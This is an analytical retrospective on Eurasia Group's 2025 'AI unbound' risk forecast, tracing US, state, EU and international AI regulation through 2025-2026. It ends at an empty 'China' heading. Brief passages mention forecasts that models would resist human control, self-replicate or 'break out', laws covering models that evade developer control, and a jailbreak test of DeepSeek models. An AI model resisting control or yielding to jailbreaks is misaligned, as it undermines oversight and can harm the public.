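# Eurasia Group's 2025 "AI unbound" forecast and how it turned out

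## What Eurasia Group forecast in January 2025

Eurasia Group is a New York consultancy that advises companies and investors on political risk. Ian Bremmer founded the firm in 1998. Each January it publishes Top Risks, a list of the ten political risks it considers "most likely to play out over the course of the year" (*Top Risks 2025*, 2025). The 2025 list came out on 6 January, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and had "AI unbound" in eighth place. Eurasia Group forecast that governments would loosen their rules on AI and cooperate less, while companies kept building more capable systems without adequate safeguards.

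Bremmer wrote the 2025 edition with Cliff Kupchan, then the firm's chairman. According to his Eurasia Group biography, Kupchan specialized in Russia and US foreign policy and had worked in the Clinton State Department and for a House committee. Both authors come from foreign policy, not computing, and they treat AI mostly as a problem of governments and their incentives.

Bremmer said the firm weighed impact, likelihood and imminence together when ranking risks for the 2026 edition, AlterNet reported. If it used the same method for the 2025 edition, eighth place does not mean eighth most probable, because a likely but mild risk could rank next to an unlikely but severe one.

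Risk 1 on the 2025 list was the "G-Zero", Bremmer's name for a world in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to lead. He and the economist Nouriel Roubini popularised the term in a 2011 *Foreign Affairs* article. Some people who heard it at Davos that year took it for advocacy, but Bremmer replied in Eurasia Group's *Ian Bremmer and Nouriel Roubini explain why a "G-Zero World" means conflict* (2011) that the G-Zero "isn't aspirational, it's analytic". Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) argued that the United States had the power to lead but not the will, that China could not lead even if it wanted to, and that the other rich democracies were too weak at home to step in. They called this lack of leadership "the force behind all the Top Risks". For AI, it meant that nobody would organise common safeguards.

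### "Ungoverned AI" and the fall from fourth place

AI was also on the 2024 list, as Risk 4, "Ungoverned AI". In 2023 the leading American AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, and the United States, China and most of the G20 had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, the European Union had agreed on its AI Act, and the United Nations had convened an advisory group that included Bremmer. Eurasia Group (2024) predicted that these efforts would fall short and that technology companies would remain "largely unconstrained".

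The firm gave four causes for the gap. First, politics would limit the rules to those that governments could agree on and companies did not mind. Second, inertia would set in as leaders turned to wars and the economy, and only "a major crisis" would then make AI a top priority again. Third, governments and companies would defect from non-binding promises as the money and strategic advantage in AI became obvious. Fourth, the technology was advancing fast. The firm estimated that AI capabilities were doubling roughly every six months.

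The firm's 2024 AI forecast included one claim that was easy to check, that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year, and OpenAI did not. The broader claim, that governance would fall behind the technology, is harder to grade. In *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024*, GZERO Media, the firm's media arm, gave several of the ten forecasts a clear verdict, such as "dead-on" or "another solid prediction". For AI, it mentioned distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan and added that far greater disruptions are "surely still ahead of us", but it did not assess whether governance had fallen behind.

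AI dropped four places in Eurasia Group's 2025 risk ranking, probably more because of competition from other risks than because Bremmer was less worried about it. Trump's hold on government, his economic policy and a breakdown between Washington and Beijing took ranks two to four. Bremmer sounded no calmer about AI in an interview for CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* (2025), where he said regulation was not keeping up with innovation.

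Eurasia Group ranked "AI unbound" eighth among its ten risks, which was high compared with AI's place in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), published nine days later. The Forum surveyed people in business, government, academia and international organisations, who ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 31st of 33 risks over the next two years, down from 29th the year before. The Forum warned against complacency about this risk. The difference in rank overstates the disagreement, because respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation first and the Forum blamed AI tools for part of its spread, so some of the worry about AI was counted under that risk. The methods also differed, as Bremmer and Kupchan picked ten political risks on their own judgement, while the Forum pooled many people's answers about a fixed list.

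### The argument

In 2023, leading researchers called for a six-month pause in AI development, and world leaders met in Britain to discuss the dangers. By January 2025, according to "AI unbound", most governments hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing its economic benefits, and prominent executives who had once warned of the risks were playing them down in public. Bremmer and Kupchan expected the few existing rules to erode.

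"AI unbound" used Washington as its main example. Trump was about to give influence to Silicon Valley figures such as David Sacks, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who saw guardrails as a handicap in the contest with China. He had also promised to repeal Biden's October 2023 AI order (Executive Order 14110), and Eurasia Group thought the repeal threatened to "dismantle safety testing procedures for high-risk AI systems".

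What the order demanded was narrower than that phrase suggests. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report three kinds of information:

- their training plans;
- how they protected a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

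Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Section 4.2 did not require companies to pass a test or hold back a model that did badly. Trump revoked the order before the end of the month and instructed officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

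California had nearly adopted stronger rules. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, holds the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report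 a safety incident to the state's attorney general. An analysis for the California State Assembly called these requirements "not onerous", partly because the developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. This gave some support to Bremmer and Kupchan's aside that the bill might make a comeback. They dismissed the other states' laws as a confusing patchwork and expected no comprehensive law from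 Congress.

While legislators hesitated, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were spreading (Bremmer and Kupchan call them open-source). Many had minimal safeguards, and people could share them privately between computers, which made them nearly impossible to contain. Bremmer and Kupchan saw little interest in trying. Even in Europe, which had the most comprehensive AI law in the world, they detected "buyer's remorse and regulatory fatigue". The next AI Safety Summit, in Paris, had been renamed the AI Action Summit, which they took as a sign of the same mood.

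A country that fears losing business to its rivals might still accept limits if they did too, but Eurasia Group expected less of this cooperation in a G-Zero world. It expected Trump to dismantle the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, and step back from joint work on AI in the G7. Developing countries mostly wanted access to AI and cared less about its risks. Eurasia Group saw the "biggest danger" in relations between Washington and Beijing. Both had an interest in preventing a catastrophe, but they had needed more than a year just to agree on keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and trust between them was declining.

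Eurasia Group expected the race to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to speed up with no agreement to slow it. In a box on energy, it predicted that AI would run into a shortage of available power in 2025, with a growing danger of price surges and outages where data centres were outpacing the grid, as in Texas and around Washington, DC. It expected the shortage to affect where companies built but not to stop them from building.

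The last step concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, using software or other tools, with little supervision. Eurasia Group argued that deploying agents in hospitals, financial markets and supply chains with fewer checks raises the chance of a catastrophic accident. An agent that optimises supply chains could cause shortages by mistake, and several trading agents could react to one another and crash a market.

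This step has the least support. The accidents are all hypothetical, and Bremmer and Kupchan cite no incident or experiment that points to them. Their one chart on capabilities plots the scores of OpenAI's models on a reasoning benchmark, which shows that the models were improving but not whether people could control them. Repealing the main federal safeguard leaves "fewer checks", but if that safeguard was a duty to report, the repeal takes away information. It is not obvious how much more dangerous that makes the next model. A lot depends on whether companies test and restrain their models without a legal duty to do so. Bremmer and Kupchan plainly doubt that they will, given the competition, but they do not argue the point.

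### Ten forecasts

A forecast is worth checking only if events could have counted against it. The ten most important claims in "AI unbound" vary considerably in how well they meet that standard.

1. The repeal of the Biden AI order threatens safety testing. The repeal itself is easy to verify. The threat is not, unless one asks whether the government in fact tested less afterwards.
2. Comprehensive federal AI legislation remains unlikely. A single act of Congress would have gone against this.
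3. SB 1047 may return in California, and no other state can match it on extreme risks. The word "may" makes the first half safe whatever happens. A law of similar force in another state would sink the second.
4. Open-weight models spread, and there is little appetite to control them. A serious attempt by a major government to restrict their release would count against this.
5. The European Union tires of regulation. Fatigue is a mood, but delays and cuts to the AI Act are public events, and so is their absence.
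6. Washington drops AI coordination with its allies, though the national AI safety institutes probably keep working together. Both halves are about meetings and joint projects that either go on or stop.
7. A meaningful agreement on AI safety between the United States and China is unlikely. A signed text would be strong evidence against it, after some quarrelling over "meaningful".
8. AI agents act with minimal human oversight and help users manipulate markets and spread disinformation. The first part is a question of what products can do. The second needs documented cases.
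9. Frontier models increasingly resist human control, and the risk of a catastrophic accident or an uncontrollable "breakout" grows. Experiments can look for resistance. The growth of the risk cannot be checked in the same way.
10. Meaningful constraints will probably come only when developers hit hard limits on data, compute, energy or funding. A strong rule with some other origin would count against this, but the authors set no deadline and do not define "meaningful".

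The forecasts that are easiest to check were also fairly likely to come true. Trump had already promised the repeal, and Congress was not close to passing a comprehensive law, so being right about these deserves only modest credit. The forecasts about agents and about resistance to control were bolder, but they were also the most loosely worded.

"Risk will grow" is the hardest claim to check. Risk can grow in a year when nothing goes wrong, and an accident wouldn't prove that it had grown, since accidents also happen when risk is falling. The best anyone can do is look at things that should change with the risk, such as how models behave in tests, how often they do real damage, and what safeguards exist to prevent it.

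Bremmer and Kupchan gave no numerical probabilities in "AI unbound", relying instead on "will", "likely" and "probably". Numbers would have helped, because a forecaster who gives many events a 70 per cent chance can check whether about 70 per cent of them happen. In *10 biggest world threats of 2025, ranked*, a video about the same list, Bremmer (2025) did put the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine that year at better than even. On AI, he said only that the talks with China would "probably" break down and that Trump would "likely" unwind the Biden AI order.

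The opening paragraph of "AI unbound", which Eurasia Group (2025) also put on its website, predicts that new models in 2025 will be able to "create self-replicas". This is the most startling prediction in the text, but it is not among the ten because the text never returns to it. It is unclear whether Eurasia Group meant a laboratory demonstration or uncontrolled copies on the internet.

The tenth forecast is the most important, and Eurasia Group (2025) repeated it almost word for word in the short summary in its press release. A year earlier, the firm had expected a major crisis to finally force governments to act. In the 2025 text, it dropped the crisis and said that only shortages of data, compute, energy or money could bring meaningful constraints. In the video, Bremmer returned to the older view: "we're only gonna realize it when the crises hit." If a government tightened its rules because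 an AI system had frightened it, that would count as a success for the older forecast but a miss for the one published in January 2025.

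## US rules on AI in 2025

### Safety testing without the Biden order

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day in office. This immediately ended the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government before release (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025). Work on new rules under the order also stopped. But agencies had already finished many of the reports and recommendations Biden had requested, and an industry lobbyist told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that these would probably stay in place unless an agency replaced them.

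Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January. It imposed no safety duties on developers. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American "global AI dominance". It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

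The federal government kept its AI testing body but renamed it. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate what their models could do in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It was also to look for backdoors in foreign models and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

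In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The task list partly supports both views. The testing of dangerous capabilities survived, but Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that fits known threats like hacking better than more speculative ones.

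The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers, and that NIST remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. It also called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", but proposed nothing comparable for the companies that build frontier models.

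CAISI continued to test AI models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they were much more likely than American models to comply with harmful requests when given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) said the centre had tested models for safety since the Biden years.

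The first forecast was about half right. The repeal ended the duty to report, which had applied to every developer above the computing threshold. It left government testing in place, which had relied on voluntary agreements under Biden as well. CAISI had inherited agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company without one could now keep its test results private. Trump did not ask companies to submit their strongest models before release until June 2026, and the request was voluntary, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

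### Congress, the president and the states

The second forecast, that Congress would pass no comprehensive AI law, was correct. The closest it came was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers only intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Eurasia Group did not foresee that the main fight in Congress would be over whether to stop states from regulating AI.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed it. Under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to some federal money, though people disagreed about how much. According to Insurance Journal (2025), they would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the language held $42 billion of broadband funding "hostage".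 Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed the amendment with Cantwell, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. The Markup (2025) attributed the defeat to a handful of Republicans who worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states. Their opposition was enough because every Democrat also opposed the moratorium. Once it was clear that the moratorium would fail, its supporters had little reason to keep voting for it, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it in the Senate, voted to remove it. On 4 July Trump signed the budget without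 it.

The idea soon came back. Its supporters tried to put pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, into the annual defence bill, and Congress again declined, according to JD Supra's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*. On 11 December Trump acted alone. His order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". It set deadlines for several lines of attack:

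- Within 30 days, the attorney general was to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- Within 90 days, the Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states on it ineligible for certain broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output.
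- Trump's advisers were to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress, which would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

None of this voided a state law, because a president cannot do that by executive order. Such an order only instructs the officials who work for the president. Under the Constitution, Congress can override state law by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote in a post quoted by Government Technology that the December order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action".

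The task force therefore had to persuade judges, and Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought it was unlikely to succeed. One argument was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives this challenge unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses, and the AI laws in dispute treat local and outside developers alike. Supporters of the argument pointed instead to *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Bullock doubted that a judge would overrule a legislature's view of what safety is worth. The other argument was that existing federal regulations already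 override the state laws, but there were few federal AI regulations.

Bullock thought the threat to funding was more serious because it could work without a court ever ruling on a state's law. Probably more than $21 billion in broadband money was at stake. But poor, rural and mostly conservative states need that money most. California and New York, which had just passed the most important laws on frontier AI, can afford to go without it, so the threat put little pressure on them.

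### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had described an earlier draft as the vetoed bill's successor. Eurasia Group had thought SB 1047 could come back, and it did, though in a much milder form.

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries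 out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. A developer must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model before releasing it.

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers report serious incidents to it, and the largest also send it confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to CalMatters. The law protects employees who report dangers. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement or, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted, does not comply with its own framework. The last of these is probably the most useful part of SB 53, because AI companies had been publishing safety policies for years and could now be fined for ignoring them.

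| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Written protocol before training | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; transparency report on release |
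| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on almost every row of the table. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to document their practices and describe them truthfully. SB 1047 also allowed much larger fines, up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in computing costs. Legislators softened SB 53 before passing it. According to the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to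 those that cause actual harm.

New York followed a similar path. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. IAPP reported that it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly safety reviews, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with California's. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state laws.

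Hochul signed the June text of New York's RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amending bill followed on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The agreed version requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. New York defines these developers much as California does. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services evaluates these developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

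Eurasia Group's specific claim about the states held up. It wrote that no other state had "the clout or ability" to match SB 1047 on extreme risks, and neither state law of 2025 does. But "AI unbound" was too pessimistic in its broader picture of safeguards eroding while the states produced a confusing patchwork. Two large states put binding duties on frontier developers in a year when the federal government dropped its own, and they used largely the same words. Hochul had to give up much of the RAISE Act to get that uniformity, so it came partly from settling on the weaker text.

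### Open-weight models

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In mathematics and programming, it came close to OpenAI's o1, which was then among the best reasoning models. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and use them commercially. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed as many expensive chips as they had assumed.

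The Action Plan promoted powerful open-weight models rather than trying to restrict them as dangerous. It argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards, and that America therefore needed leading open models "founded on American values". It proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models, and it left the decision to release a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer". It did call for tighter controls on chip exports, and it asked CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and security flaws.

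Eurasia Group had written that there seemed to be "little appetite to try" to contain open models. This was correct and, if anything, understated, because by July the US government was promoting them. Bremmer and Kupchan treated the spread of open models mainly as a loss of control, while the White House worried more about whose models would spread. R1 gave it good reason to worry, since an American restriction would not have stopped anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

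### The case for deregulation

Supporters of the repeal thought the Biden AI order came too early. The Action Plan argued that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On this view, the reports were a minor nuisance, and the danger was the rules that would follow once officials had the reports.

R1 strengthens this argument. The order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations on the theory that the computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. Training operations are commonly estimated by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying R1, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.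 By January 2025, a regulator relying on the 2023 threshold would have overlooked models like R1.

The second argument was that regulation protects big companies. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and the December order stated that 50 sets of state rules are hardest on start-ups. The argument has some merit, since small companies can't hire lawyers for every state as large ones can. Eurasia Group noted that the Biden administration had written its order "in close collaboration with Big Tech".

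Trump also cited competition with China. The December order described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". LAist reported his complaint that "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi." The argument is that American companies will lose time they cannot spare if they must satisfy dozens of legislatures while their Chinese rivals answer to one government.

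Critics had a good reply to the claim that regulation favours incumbents. The Biden order's threshold exempted almost every start-up, and SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so these rules fell on the companies they supposedly favoured. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal pre-emption of state AI laws, which suggests they did not think those laws helped them. The claim fits other laws better, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the December order criticised by name.

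The claim that the rules slowed America down is harder to support. The Biden order, which Trump repealed, required only reports from the leading companies. SB 53, which Newsom signed, requires safety protocols "of the sort that every frontier developer already creates and publishes", as Bullock put it. Stricter rules might well have caused delays, and SB 1047's ban on risky releases could have caused long ones, but neither the Biden order nor SB 53 contained such a ban.

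Some critics objected on safety grounds. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms asked lawmakers to strike the moratorium. In their appeal, which PBS quoted, the Florida mother Megan Garcia objected that it gave AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, expected the repeal to embolden companies to put safety measures on hold. He told IAPP that the country was "in the middle of a live experiment" to find out whether the industry could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily, as it had long argued. No binding frontier safety law was in force anywhere in the United States until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

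## Europe, international cooperation and China in 2025

### The European Union

On 2 August 2025 the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply to every company that put a new one on the EU market, including American companies. This gave Europe a binding law on frontier models five months before California had one. It partly contradicts the fifth forecast, in which Bremmer and Kupchan expected the European Union to tire of regulation. But they were right that support for regulation was weakening. In the same year the European Commission, the EU's executive, dropped one AI law and proposed to delay a large part of another.

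The dropped law, the AI Liability Directive, was a 2022 proposal to help people sue over harm from AI. A claimant usually has to show that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is difficult when only the company can see how its system works. The directive would have let courts presume the causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025 and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

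The Commission said it was withdrawing the AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris on the day of the announcement, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) raised the possibility that American opposition had influenced the decision. The speech itself probably came too late for that, since a work programme takes weeks to prepare. One committee of the European Parliament had also called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Claimants still had some recourse under a separate 2024 EU directive, which treats software as a product for which the maker is liable. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law.

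European AI regulation gained more from the duties that took effect in August than it lost with the liability proposal. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission's AI Office and assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists loss of control over the model among these risks. Even if European policymakers were playing down existential risk as a distraction, as Bremmer and Kupchan had written, they still required companies to plan for it.

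The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden order and SB 53. DeepSeek's R1 would still have fallen below that threshold, although the Commission can designate smaller models. The Act also exempts some open models from part of the documentation requirements, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act therefore did little about the open-weight models that worried Eurasia Group.

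Companies could show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered in July 2025. More than 25 companies signed it, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Meta refused to sign. For the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone and relied on what the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described these powers as "among the most far-reaching" that any government had claimed over frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.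 The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The fatigue showed in the delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI in areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed a delay itself, in the Digital Omnibus package. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, with a latest possible start date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates instead. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according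 to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other enforcement for those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
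| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators gave practical reasons for the delay in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The standards that companies would use to prove compliance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check it. These are fair reasons to postpone a rule, but they don't explain why the Omnibus also removed machinery from the full set of high-risk rules, or why employers now only have to "support" their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. But the Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power and banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

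Eurasia Group was therefore right that the EU would relax its AI rules but wrong about which ones. The EU postponed no part of the AI Act during 2025, and the rules for frontier models took effect on time. The later delay still matters for the accidents Eurasia Group feared, because many AI systems in medicine and critical infrastructure are among those given extra time to comply.

### Allies and the United Nations

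The sixth forecast was that Trump would drop coordination on AI with America's allies, though technical work among the national AI safety institutes would "probably continue". Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him telling heads of state that he had not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised the AI Act as onerous. He did offer cooperation, but with other countries as customers and the United States as their supplier. According to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), he wanted the United States to be "the partner of choice" for countries adopting AI.

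More than 60 governments, including China's, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). The United States and Britain declined. According to Newsday (2025), a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". That objection was different from Vance's complaint about Europe. The declaration was not binding and contained little about dangerous capabilities, so the refusals removed no safeguard. The American refusal is evidence of how far the country's policy had moved in the fifteen months since the Bletchley Park declaration.

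Eurasia Group's forecast that Trump would "dismantle" the EU–US Trade and Technology Council was right in substance, though too strongly worded. He never formally abolished the council, but its ministers, who had last met in April 2024, did not meet in 2025. The EU–US joint statement on trade that August mentioned AI mainly in connection with the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

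"AI unbound" was less accurate about the G7, the group of seven rich democracies. The United States continued to take part in the group's work on AI, though the leaders mostly discussed how to spread AI faster. At their summit in Canada in June, they issued a joint statement that concentrated on helping governments and small businesses adopt AI and on supplying it with energy. A G7 scheme under which AI companies voluntarily report how they manage risks also published its first reports in 2025.

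The safety institutes did keep working together, although both the British and American ones dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and in December their international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US government had also left its institute's staff out of the delegation to Paris. But the network published a joint exercise in testing AI agents in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic let both institutes test their systems. Bremmer and Kupchan deserve some credit, because a simpler version of their argument would have implied that this work would stop too.

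The strongest evidence against faltering cooperation comes from the United Nations. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual "global dialogue" on AI governance. The UN advisory body on which Bremmer served had recommended a panel and a policy dialogue the year before. The panel's job is to summarise research for governments without telling them what to do. It does not cover military AI, and it cannot inspect companies or set rules. It resembles the UN's climate science panel, which has given governments a shared set of facts but has not settled who should cut emissions.

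In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But in the same week Trump proposed an international effort to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July, possibly based in Shanghai. Governments were still creating forums, but the two leading AI powers disagreed about the forums' purpose. This fits the G-Zero idea quite well, although the idea is hard to disprove because it allows for both cooperation and its absence.

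### China

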